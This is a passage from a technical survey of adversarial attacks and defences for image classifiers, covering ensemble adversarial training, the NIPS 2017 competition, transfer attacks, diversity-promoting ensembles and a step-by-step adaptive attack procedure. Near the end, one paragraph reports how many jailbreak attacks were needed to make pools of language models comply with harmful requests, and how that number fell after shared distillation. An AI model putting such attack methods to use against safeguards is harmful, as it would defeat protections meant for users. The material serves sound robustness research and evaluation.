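Tramèr and colleagues also give a theorem about future transfer attacks. Informally, it bounds a classifier's error under a future attack if the classifier resists the attacks from its fixed sources and the future attack is not much stronger on average than those in training. They adapt the result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another.

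The formal version limits the gap between the average loss on N training examples and the expected loss under the future attack. With high probability, the gap is at most

discrepancy + 2R + a term proportional to 1/√N.

R measures how easily models of this kind can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. With enough data, only the discrepancy matters. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of these models, between how often the two agree on examples from a training attack and how often they agree on examples from the future attack, averaged over the training attacks. Suppose there is one training attack, and some pair agrees on 90% of its examples but on only 40% of the future attack's. The discrepancy is then at least 0.5, and a classifier with 10% error in training could have 60% error on the future attack without violating the bound.

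Nobody can calculate the discrepancy for an attack that does not exist yet. For large neural networks, the discrepancy may also be close to its maximum of 1. If such networks can distinguish two attacks' examples, two of the networks can agree on nearly all of one attack's examples and disagree on nearly all of the other's. The theorem gives a condition for generalising to new attacks but no reason to think that real attacks meet it. Tramèr and colleagues considered stronger guarantees infeasible for ImageNet and relied on experiments.

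### The ImageNet test

They trained two Inception v3 classifiers this way, one with two fixed sources and one with three, and an Inception ResNet v2 with two. They attacked these classifiers with examples made on three networks not used in training, which were Inception v4 and two ResNets with 50 and 101 layers. They ran five attacks on each of the three networks and on all three combined, which made 20 transfer attacks. The five were FGSM, its least-likely-class variant, that variant with a random first step, BIM, and PGD with a Carlini-Wagner loss. The attacks used 10,000 test images and a budget of 16/256.

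| Classifier | Training | Clean error | White-box single-step error | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
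| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The last column gives the highest of the 20 error rates, so it does not correspond to a union accuracy.

Ensemble training reduced the worst transfer error by about seven percentage points compared with single-step training, but raised the error on clean images by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third fixed source lowered the transfer error by only 0.6 points, but raised the white-box single-step error by 13.3 points because the classifier trained less often on attacks against itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the model in training, and that more varied examples add little.

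The benefit did not extend to stronger white-box attacks. An iterative attack, or a single gradient step taken after a random step, caused about as much error as it did on the classifier with ordinary single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues argued that such attacks are useful to an attacker without access to the model only if they transfer reliably, which they did not at the time.

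The 20 transfer attacks are also a limited test, because they exposed the classifiers to new source models but hardly any effective new attack methods. The strongest were the FGSM attacks, which resemble the attack used in training, while the iterative ones transferred poorly. Combining the three held-out networks did not make the attacks stronger.

On MNIST, the benefit of ensemble training depended on the network. For one convolutional network, the worst error across 12 transfer attacks with ε = 0.3 was 29.3% after FGSM training, 17.2% after ensemble training with one fixed source and 14.5% with three. For a network without convolutional layers, the worst error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed source but fell to 29.8% with three.

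### Less gradient masking

Ensemble training damaged the gradient less than single-step training did. Single-step training cut the attack's approximation ratio on Inception v3 from 19% to 7%, while the two ensemble-trained versions had ratios of 13% and 18%. Two gradient steps were again more harmful than a random step followed by one gradient step, as expected if the gradient is informative.

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions lead to an error. For each of 500 images, they searched for up to 100 changes of size ε, at right angles to one another, that each fooled the classifier. On the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 such changes for 30% of the images. After single-step training, with ε at 10 or more on the 0–255 scale, they found none for about 80% of the images but 90 or more for most of the others. After ensemble training, only a small fraction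 of images had many such changes. The search follows the model's gradient, so gradient masking may explain why it found none for some images.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

When designers test their own defence, they also choose the attacks used against it. Google Brain avoided this by holding a competition at NIPS 2017 in which separate teams submitted attacks and defences. Attack programs could not query the defences. The organisers ran every attack on the same images, then ran every defence on the resulting images. For each batch of 100 images, they chose the maximum L∞ perturbation at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

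The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the first development round, with a mean accuracy of 95.3% over all attacks, compared with 89.9% for the second-placed defence. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, and the model classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model's weights, which allowed others to calculate white-box attacks against it. Many teams built their final defences on the model.

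The final round used 5,000 secret images. After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Final defence | Rank | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the ensemble-trained model | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the ensemble-trained model (Rafael Moraes) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
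| The ensemble-trained model alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's mean score happens to equal the ensemble-trained model's score in the first round. The winning team's defence was a network that predicts the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it. Like the ensemble-trained model, this network learned from attacks on other classifiers, since the team trained it on FGSM and BIM examples made against many models.

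The two rankings differ because one bad result barely changes a mean over many attacks. The winner's total of 691,044 correct answers implies that 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores. If one of them cuts a defence's accuracy from 95% to 12%, the mean falls by about 0.6 percentage points. Many of the attacks were also weak. The FGSM baseline fooled defences 34.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best untargeted attack, and the mean included targeted attacks, which were weaker still. A real attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the worst score is more relevant to security.

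Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on their model did better in the worst case. Ensemble training alone can't explain this, since the same model had a worst-case accuracy of 1.9% without random changes to the input image. Those changes probably protected the model from attacks calculated on the released weights, which didn't account for the image being altered before it reached the model. An attack that averaged its gradient over such changes might have fooled the model more often.

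### Attacks that transfer better

The TSAIL team also won both attack tracks, with a method that soon undermined the assumption that iterative attacks transfer poorly. It adds momentum to BIM, in the form of a running total of past gradients:

total = μ × previous total + current gradient ÷ its L1 norm.

The momentum attack then moves each pixel by the sign of the running total. If μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are 5, −3 and 4, BIM moves the pixel up, down and up again. The running totals are 5, 2 and 6, so the momentum attack moves it up every time. Directions that persist across steps are less likely to depend on quirks of the source model.

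Other researchers varied the input. One method randomly resizes and pads the image before calculating each gradient, so the change must work on many versions of the image. Another smooths the gradient with a blur filter, which approximates averaging the gradient over shifted copies of the image.

A third approach changes how the attacker calculates the gradient. ResNets and similar networks contain blocks that turn an input z into z + f(z), where a skip connection carries the unchanged z. The slope of such a block is 1 + f′(z), where the 1 comes from the skip connection. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) multiply f′(z) by a factor below 1, so that a larger share of the gradient comes through the skip connections. They found that this made examples transfer better in almost all cases, including to defended models.

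In an April 2020 note added to their paper, Tramèr and colleagues report that this attack cut the accuracy of their best ImageNet model to 22% at 16/255. In their own transfer test, that model's lowest accuracy had been 73%. The attack left every model in that test with at most 22% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues add that ensemble training still helps against the newer attacks, but that multi-step adversarial training, which researchers had by then scaled up to ImageNet, had superseded it.

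### The same models in 2025 and 2026

The ensemble-trained models are still common targets, for example in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025). *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares seven attacks on them, using 1,000 images from the NIPS competition and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows success rates for five of these attacks, all with an ordinary Inception v3 as the source model.

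| Attack | How it searches | Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | Builds up momentum with large trial steps | 64.3% | 9.8% |
| RAP | Calculates gradients at nearby points where the attack works badly | 80.1% | 8.3% |
| MuMoDIG | Combines gradients along paths from other images | 76.1% | 20.6% |
| PGN | Prefers regions where the loss is nearly flat | 89.6% | 46.2% |
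| AFA | Combines two measures of flatness and varies the points it samples | 95.4% | 50.9% |

Ensemble training still helps a lot, since even AFA, the paper's new attack, succeeds about half as often on the defended model. But how much it helps depends heavily on the attack. RAP does better than MuMoDIG on the ordinary model but almost always fails on the defended one, so a test using only RAP would make the defence look nearly complete.

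AFA's success rate against the ensemble-trained model ranged from 44.7% to 57.1% across four source models, and reached 71.6% with an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 as the source. Against an ensemble-trained Inception v3, it ranged from 59.3% to 81.6% across the same five sources. These rates count every misclassified image and come from different images and source models than the 2020 figure of 22% accuracy, so they do not show whether attacks have improved since then.

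Smaller budgets do not restore the earlier results. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) attacks the same three models with ε = 0.03, about half of 16/255, using a 50-layer ResNet as the source. Plain PGD succeeds on 10.2% and 9.4% of images for the two Inception v3 versions and on 5.9% for the Inception ResNet v2. The best combination of techniques raises these rates to 51.0%, 45.4% and 33.9%. The same combination fools the ordinary versions of the two networks 67.2% and 59.2% of the time. The paper calls the defended models "robust ensembles", but each is a single classifier.

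The denoising network that won the competition has fared worse. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 100 transfer attacks at 16/255, using a 50-layer ResNet as the main source. The denoising defence misclassified 8.8% of images under FGSM, 17.9% under the momentum attack and 42.0% with random resizing and padding. Under OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, it misclassified 98.1%. An adversarially trained model's error rose only from 40.0% under FGSM to 60.9% under OPS. Anyone choosing between the two on FGSM results alone would have picked the denoising defence, which did far worse under OPS. The adversarially trained model's error was also about 40% under BIM and the momentum attack, so many of those errors may not be due to the attacks.

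### A new source or a new method

A transfer attack can be new to a defence because it uses an unfamiliar source model or searches for perturbations differently. Ensemble adversarial training has done fairly well against unfamiliar sources. In the original ImageNet test, the worst error on attacks from three networks not used in training stayed within 7 to 11 percentage points of the clean error. Tramèr and colleagues got similar results with other held-out sources.

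The evidence on new attack methods is much less favourable. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, changing the method while keeping Inception v3 as the source moved the success rate on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 8.3% to 50.9%. Changing the source among four networks while keeping AFA moved it by only 12.4 points. Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 are the two designs used as fixed sources when this model was trained, yet AFA examples from them still fooled it 50.9% and 71.6% of the time. Training on single-step examples from a network evidently does not protect against better attacks from the same kind of network.

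Some evidence points in the other direction. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues in which ensemble-trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 resisted adversarial examples produced by a neural network, often better than models trained on iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues did not test query attacks on their own models, but they note that an attacker who sees the model's confidence scores could estimate its gradient and then use a single step with a random start. That single-step attack was already effective against these models in the white-box setting.

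Models trained on multi-step attacks appear to resist new transfer methods better than ensemble-trained models do. In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) ran six recent transfer attacks from two sources against four current ImageNet defences based on adversarial training, with an average success rate of 12.1%. The comparison is loose because the newer defences use larger and more modern networks and the average covers perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.

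## Combining the predictions of several classifiers

Some ensemble defences average the outputs of several networks or count their votes, in the hope that an altered image will fool only a few of them. Ensemble adversarial training instead uses several networks during training but only one to make predictions.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ensemble of twelve maxout networks against FGSM. They trained the networks on MNIST with different random seeds for the starting weights, dropout and the order of the training images. With ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error was 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it used the gradient of one member. A single maxout network had 89.4% error in the paper's main experiment, so the other eleven networks added almost no protection.

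### What averaging can gain

A linear model shows why. Suppose M linear classifiers look at the same image, and call the correct class's score minus a rival's score the lead. If the ensemble averages the scores, its lead is the average of the members' leads, and the gradient of its lead is the average of their gradients:

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M.

FGSM lowers this lead by ε‖ḡ‖₁, where ‖ḡ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of ḡ. If all members have the same gradient, ḡ equals that gradient, and the attack works as well on the ensemble as on one member.

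If the members' gradients are independent and equal in size, their entries partly cancel when averaged. Averaging M independent numbers centred on zero reduces their typical size by a factor of √M, so the attack's effect shrinks by about the same factor. To shift the average score of three members as much as the score of one, the attacker needs a budget about 1.7 times larger, or 14/255 instead of 8/255. The exact factor depends on how the entries vary. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, using three independent members would halve the shift in the score from 0.96 to 0.48.

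Real gradients are usually between identical and independent. If every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ, the average gradient is √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M) times as long as a single gradient. The table shows how many times larger the attacker's budget must be as a result.

| Cosine similarity between members | 3 members | 12 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.41 |
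| 0.2 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.46 | No limit |

Even a modest similarity keeps the gain small. At a cosine similarity of 0.2, the attacker never needs more than 2.24 times the original budget, however many members the ensemble has.

The twelve MNIST networks were clearly far from independent. If their gradients had been independent, a perturbation of ε = 0.25 would have affected the ensemble about as much as 0.07 affects one network. Inkawhich's small MNIST classifier got 87% of images right at 0.10, but this ensemble got only 9% right at 0.25. An attack on one independent member would have been weaker still, because it would have moved the average by only a twelfth as much as it moved that member. But the test can't measure the networks' similarity precisely, because the ensemble misclassifies nearly every image at ε = 0.25, so the two attacks' error rates can't differ much.

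Combining ordinary classifiers would not make them robust at the usual perturbation budgets, even if they were fully independent. Carlini and Wagner fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier with an average change of about one step on the 0–255 scale. Raising that to eight steps through averaging alone would take 64 independent classifiers.

### Why opposed gradients are hard to obtain

If two members had exactly opposite gradients of equal length, the average gradient would be zero, and any small change that hurt one member would help the other. An ensemble of linear classifiers with this property would be useless, because a zero average gradient means that the ensemble's lead is the same for every image, so it can't tell the classes apart.

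Neural networks can have opposed gradients at one image and still classify well, because their gradients vary between inputs. For the same reason, the protection that opposed gradients give an ensemble may not extend far from that image, and they can produce gradient masking instead of robustness. Suppose that changing one pixel by d gives the correct class a lead of 2 − d in one member and 2 + d − d² in another. At the clean image the gradients are −1 and +1, so they cancel and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But the average lead is 2 − d²/2, which is negative once d exceeds 2. With a budget of 3, PGD from almost any random start would find the error.

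The gradients of more than two members can't all be directly opposed to one another. If M gradients each have length 1, the squared length of their sum is M + M(M − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average cosine between pairs. This can't be negative, so ρ can't be lower than −1/(M − 1), which is −1 for two members but only −0.25 for five.

Members also have to recognise the same classes in the same images, which encourages them to use the same cues. Liang and Pun found signs of one such cue. They attacked ten image classifiers of different designs, averaged the ten changes for each image, and compared the average with the image's fine detail, extracted using a Laplacian filter, which measures how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours. The cosine similarity was about −0.2, meaning that the averaged attack tended to weaken fine detail. Unrelated directions in images of this size would typically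 have a cosine within 0.003 of zero. With only one classifier the similarity was close to zero, so the shared part must be a small fraction of each attack that shows up only when averaging cancels the rest.

### Training members to differ

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to end up alike, so many defences add a term to the training loss that rewards differences between them. The kind of difference rewarded varies from one defence to another.

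*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which is based on the probabilities that members give to wrong classes. Older measures of diversity rewarded members for making different errors. For accurate networks that would mean giving up correct answers, so Pang and colleagues leave out the correct class. They scale each member's vector of wrong-class probabilities to length 1 and define the ensemble diversity (ED) as the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members, ED is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors.

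Suppose a picture shows a cat and two members each give "cat" a probability of 0.7. If one puts the remaining 0.3 on "dog" and the other puts it on "ship", ED is 1. If both put it on "dog", ED is 0. Since probabilities can't be negative, ED reaches 1 only when no two members give any probability to the same wrong class. The training loss is

sum of the members' cross-entropy losses − α · H(F) − β · log(ED),

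where F is the average prediction and H(F) is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The entropy term is necessary because ED depends only on the directions of the vectors and not on how much probability the wrong classes receive. Pang and colleagues prove that with α = 0, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1 whatever β is, just as in ordinary training.

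The aim is to stop a change that pushes one member towards "dog" from pushing the others there too. But the loss controls only the members' outputs on the training images, so they may still respond to an attack in the same way.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, work on the gradients directly. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

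GAL = log( sum over all pairs of members of e^(cosine similarity of their gradients) ),

which is a smooth substitute for the highest cosine among the pairs. For three members with independent gradients, GAL is log 3, or 1.10. If one pair has a cosine of 0.9 and the other two have 0, it rises to 1.50. Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus λ times GAL. The method needs networks whose units keep some slope for negative inputs, since the usual ReLU units produce gradients with so many zeros that training on GAL stalls.

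Kariyappa and Qureshi considered only attackers who can't see the weights. They made adversarial examples on a separate ensemble of five networks with the same design and training data, then tested them on the defended ensemble. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of five 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 28.8% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
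| GAL | 84.0% | 58.4% | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 70.9% | 79.6% | 66.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 74.9% | 79.7% | 74.1% |

GAL made it much harder for attacks to transfer, but ensemble adversarial training defended better against all three attacks and lost less accuracy on clean inputs. Under the momentum attack at ε = 0.09, the GAL ensemble's accuracy was only 11.7%. None of these results is for a white-box attack.

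*Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) also criticises GAL for ignoring the geometric limit on how far several gradients can spread apart and for not balancing their lengths. If two gradients point in opposite directions but one is three times as long, their average is still a third as long as the longer one, and the attacker can follow it.

*DVERGE* (2020) makes the members learn from one another's weaknesses. Take a picture of a dog and a picture of a ship. For member j, the method changes the dog picture within a budget until one of j's hidden layers responds to it as much as possible as it does to the ship. The other members then train to call the altered picture a dog. Member i's loss is

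sum over all other members j of L(fᵢ, x′ⱼ, y),

where x′ⱼ is the picture altered for member j and y is its original label. This resembles ensemble adversarial training, except that the source models are members of the ensemble and keep changing.

TRS, a method from 2021, combines gradient diversity with smoothness. For each pair of members it adds

λₐ · |cosine of their gradients| + λ_b · (largest sum of their gradient lengths near the image).

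The absolute value pushes the gradients towards right angles rather than opposite directions. The second term keeps the loss from rising steeply near the clean image, which addresses the problem of gradients that cancel only at that image. This term also makes each member harder to fool individually, so an improvement under TRS may not come from diversity.

These losses remain in use. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds compact ensembles with ADP, GAL or DVERGE. With ResNet-18 members, switching between the three losses changed each accuracy score by less than two percentage points.

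Two other defences create diversity by giving the members different tasks or different hardware-like limits. In Verma and Swami's error-correcting code defence, each class has a codeword of ones and zeros, and each member learns to predict one digit. The ensemble then picks the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. With four classes coded as 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011, any two codewords differ in at least three places, so the ensemble still gives the right answer if an attacker flips one of the five outputs. The attacker must flip at least two to change the answer, which is difficult only if the members don't fail together.

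EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues, takes a majority vote among networks with different numerical precision. On CIFAR-10 it uses one ordinary network and two that round their internal signals to 2 bits, or four possible values. Of those two, one stores its weights in 4 bits and the other in 2.

### Three ensembles under stronger attacks

In their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined ADP, the error-correcting codes and EMPIR because they seemed to be the strongest ensemble defences at the time. ADP is the ensemble mentioned earlier whose accuracy fell from 48.4% to zero at ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual budget of 8/255.

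The original results contained warning signs. At ε = 0.02, ADP was more accurate than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%). BIM also tended to lower accuracy more than PGD, although PGD's random start usually makes it the stronger attack. ADP's designers had used only ten steps of ε/10, so no pixel could move more than ε in total. If the random start put a pixel at the wrong edge of the allowed range, the attack could only return it to its clean value, which may explain why PGD did worse.

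Tramèr and colleagues then changed the attack one step at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% | – |
| Steps three times as large | 26% | 22 |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% | 6 |
| 250 steps | 10% | 10 |
| Three runs per image | 7% | 3 |
| Boundary attack on the surviving images | 5% | 2 |
| Repeated boundary attacks | 0% | 5 |

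The boundary attack, described earlier, starts from a distant misclassified image. The drops depend partly on the order of the changes, but ordinary PGD with better settings accounts for 41 of the 48 points. The original evaluation had also used BIM, PGD and the momentum attack, which are so similar that a setting that weakens one is likely to weaken the others.

The error-correcting codes had a different, numerical problem. The defence squeezed each member's output into the range 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm, which made the gradient unreliable. As a result, the designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can get more than about 10%. They took the drop from 57% at ε = 0.031 as evidence against gradient masking, but the drop was too small to show that.

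Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, used five random starts for each, and counted a success at any step, not just the last. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The simplest of the three attacks defeated EMPIR, an ensemble of three classifiers that decides by majority vote. The EMPIR paper reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three members' probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the much smaller ε = 0.031. This average is not the ideal target, because an attack needs to fool only two members to change the majority vote.

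Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original tests gave no good evidence for the underlying ideas, though they don't dismiss the ideas themselves. They also observe that ensembles of weak defences still appear weak. The calculation for linear models suggests the same, because averaging multiplies the robustness the members already have, and an ordinary network has very little.

### Ensembles of robust members

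A more promising approach is to combine classifiers that are already robust. If one adversarially trained network withstood changes of 8/255 and three such networks had independent gradients, the ensemble would withstand about 14/255. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because adversarially trained models seem to share broad visual features, which makes independent gradients unlikely.

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) prove that, under their assumptions, an ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers makes fewer errors than a single one on a set of difficult examples. Their training method, iGAT, generates adversarial examples that are hard for the whole ensemble and assigns them to members by a probabilistic rule, so that each member specialises in some of them. A second term in the loss is designed to reduce the members' worst weaknesses.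 In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with white-box and black-box attacks, adding iGAT to existing ensemble defences improved their results by up to 17%.

That figure is the best case, and it compares an ensemble with the same ensemble trained differently, so it doesn't show that the ensemble is a good use of computation. Running three networks takes three times as much computation as running one, so a fair comparison would be with a single network that uses as much computation as all three.

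Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, use an ensemble for another purpose. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and they try to recover some of it by pairing a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one. The output is

(1 − α) · ordinary network's probabilities + α · robust network's probabilities.

MixedNUTS first sets the ordinary network's probability for its top class to 1 and the rest to 0. The robust network can then change the combined prediction only if its probability for its own top class exceeds its probability for the ordinary network's top class by more than (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.5 the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so α has to be larger. At α = 0.6 the gap has to exceed 0.67.

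Suppose an attack makes the ordinary network call a cat a dog, but the robust network gives "cat" a probability of 0.85 and "dog" 0.10. The robust network's lead of 0.75 is large enough to make the combined answer "cat". If the robust network wrongly favours "dog" on a clean picture of a cat, but only by 0.5 to 0.3, the ordinary network corrects it. The method depends on the robust network being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which Bai and colleagues observed in many robust models, even under attack. They strengthen this tendency by transforming the robust network's logits with a function that has three adjustable parameters. Neither network needs retraining.

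On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 percentage points of clean accuracy over the best single robust model of the time and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for the mixture, which matters because turning the ordinary network's output into a single vote removes its gradient. MixedNUTS is good evidence that an ensemble can improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't make the classifier more robust, and it has to run a second network for every prediction.

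Ensembles can also help with certification, which means proving that no change within the budget alters the answer. If a proof method gives a lower limit for each member's lead over every wrong class, the average of the members' limits for each class is a valid lower limit for an ensemble that averages their scores. Suppose member A's limits are −0.1 over "dog" and 0.5 over "ship", and member B's are 0.5 over "dog" and −0.1 over "ship". Neither member can be certified alone, but the ensemble can, because its lead over either class is at least 0.2.

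If both members were weak against "dog", adding the second would leave the limit at −0.1. This fits the theoretical work that Bai and colleagues cite, in which ensemble robustness depends on the members' margins, the diversity of their gradients and the diversity of their runner-up classes. A certificate can't fall when someone finds a better attack, whereas an attack score can. But the proof has to cover every member, so it takes more computation as the ensemble grows.

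### Current scores on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack. It excludes some kinds of defence that AutoAttack evaluates poorly, such as classifiers with zero gradients. It also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders that lower a published score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category in July 2026.

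| Images and budget | Most robust network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four leaders are single networks, not ensembles. They use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a trained network so that it ignores small deviations of its internal features from their average. They are also very large, which suggests that extra computation has so far been at least as useful in one network as in several. This evidence is only suggestive, because the leaderboard does not hold computation constant and its newest model dates from 2024.

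Even for the leading networks, accuracy depends on the attack. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 78.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD, three points above its AutoAttack score. For the leading CIFAR-100 network, the difference is six points.

Bunzel finds that MixedNUTS, which uses the mixing approach, comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 in the L∞ category. Its gap is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the most robust network. However, its robust accuracy is 69.7%, more than five points below that network's.

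### How far models still fail together

For an ensemble to resist attack, its members must fail on different changes to an image, and a 2026 study by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measures how often models do. They count the altered versions of an image an attacker needs for a given share of the models to each fail on at least one, then divide by the number of models. For a pool of 20 models, a result of 1/20 means that one altered image was enough to fool that share.

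The number of adversarial images needed to fool all the models is estimated by running PGD on their average loss, removing the models that are fooled, and repeating the attack on the rest. This estimate is an upper bound, because a better attack might need fewer images.

They built three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers:

- The first used one simple design and the same training data, with only the starting weights varying.
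- The second kept that design but varied the training data, the random distortions applied to it and the training settings.
- The third also varied the design, with 16 convolutional networks of several kinds and four simpler networks.

At ε = 0.05, the attacker needed substantially more images for the third pool than for the other two, and the third pool kept this advantage at larger budgets. Using different random seeds gave little protection, much as with the twelve maxout networks. Varying the design seems to help more, but the third pool also had the highest clean accuracy (99.2%, compared with 98.0% and 98.3%), so some of its members may just have been harder to fool.

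Shared training can undo this diversity. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues further trained all 20 models in the varied pool on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher network. The attacker then needed clearly fewer images to fool 85% of the models, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. Testing each model separately would have missed the change. An ensemble of networks that learned from the same teacher could lose much of the benefit of using different designs.

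The pattern also appears in language models, where the attacker adds text to a harmful request instead of changing pixels. For a pool of eight models from five developers, the average number of attacks needed to make every model comply fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after all eight were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Part of such a fall can come from individual models becoming less robust. In a pool of ten smaller models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%.

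## Attacking an ensemble as a single system

To break an ensemble, an attacker only has to change its final answer. To produce that answer, the defence may process the image, run several classifiers on it and combine their outputs. An attack can miss adversarial examples if it follows the gradient through only some of these steps, or if any one step distorts the gradient. Faults like these, along with badly chosen attack settings, made ADP, the error-correcting codes and EMPIR look more robust than they were.

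### The procedure

An adaptive test of an ensemble can follow these steps:

1. Differentiate through the whole system. Write one function that takes the original image and returns the final scores, including any resizing, noise, filtering and combining.
2. Choose a loss that matches the final decision, so that it rises as the combined answer gets closer to being wrong. If the defence also rejects suspicious images, the loss has to favour images that it would accept.
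3. Replace a rough combining rule with a smooth one. A majority vote or a median is flat in many directions, so attack a version that averages the members, then try the resulting images on the real defence.
4. Average the gradient over any randomness.
5. Keep going until more steps and more random starts no longer lower the accuracy.
6. Save the altered images. Use a separate program to measure each one against the original image and classify it with the original defence.

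Step 4 is expectation over transformation (EOT). With K separate draws of the defence's random choices, r₁ to r_K, the attack follows the average gradient:

ḡ = (1/K) · [∇L(x, r₁) + ∇L(x, r₂) + … + ∇L(x, r_K)].

This matters a great deal for attacks that use only the sign of each slope. Suppose a pixel's true slope is 0.1 and the defence's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Averaging 100 draws reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time.

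### One network with many predictions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that requires all of these steps. The defence combines many predictions from a single network.

The defence makes four copies of a CIFAR-10 image, at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, scales it back up to 32×32 and adds more noise. It also shifts the copies by up to three pixels and makes small random changes to their contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies together, as 12 numbers per pixel instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human eyes, which move constantly and so never view an object as one fixed image.

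The defence then takes predictions from many layers of the network, using a small linear classifier on each. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final layer of a 152-layer ResNet, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on early or middle layers also had little effect on the other layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded that combining the layers would force an attacker to fool many of them at once. However, an attack on one layer is poor evidence of how hard it is to fool them all, just as a transfer attack is poor evidence of how well a defence resists a white-box attack.

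A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
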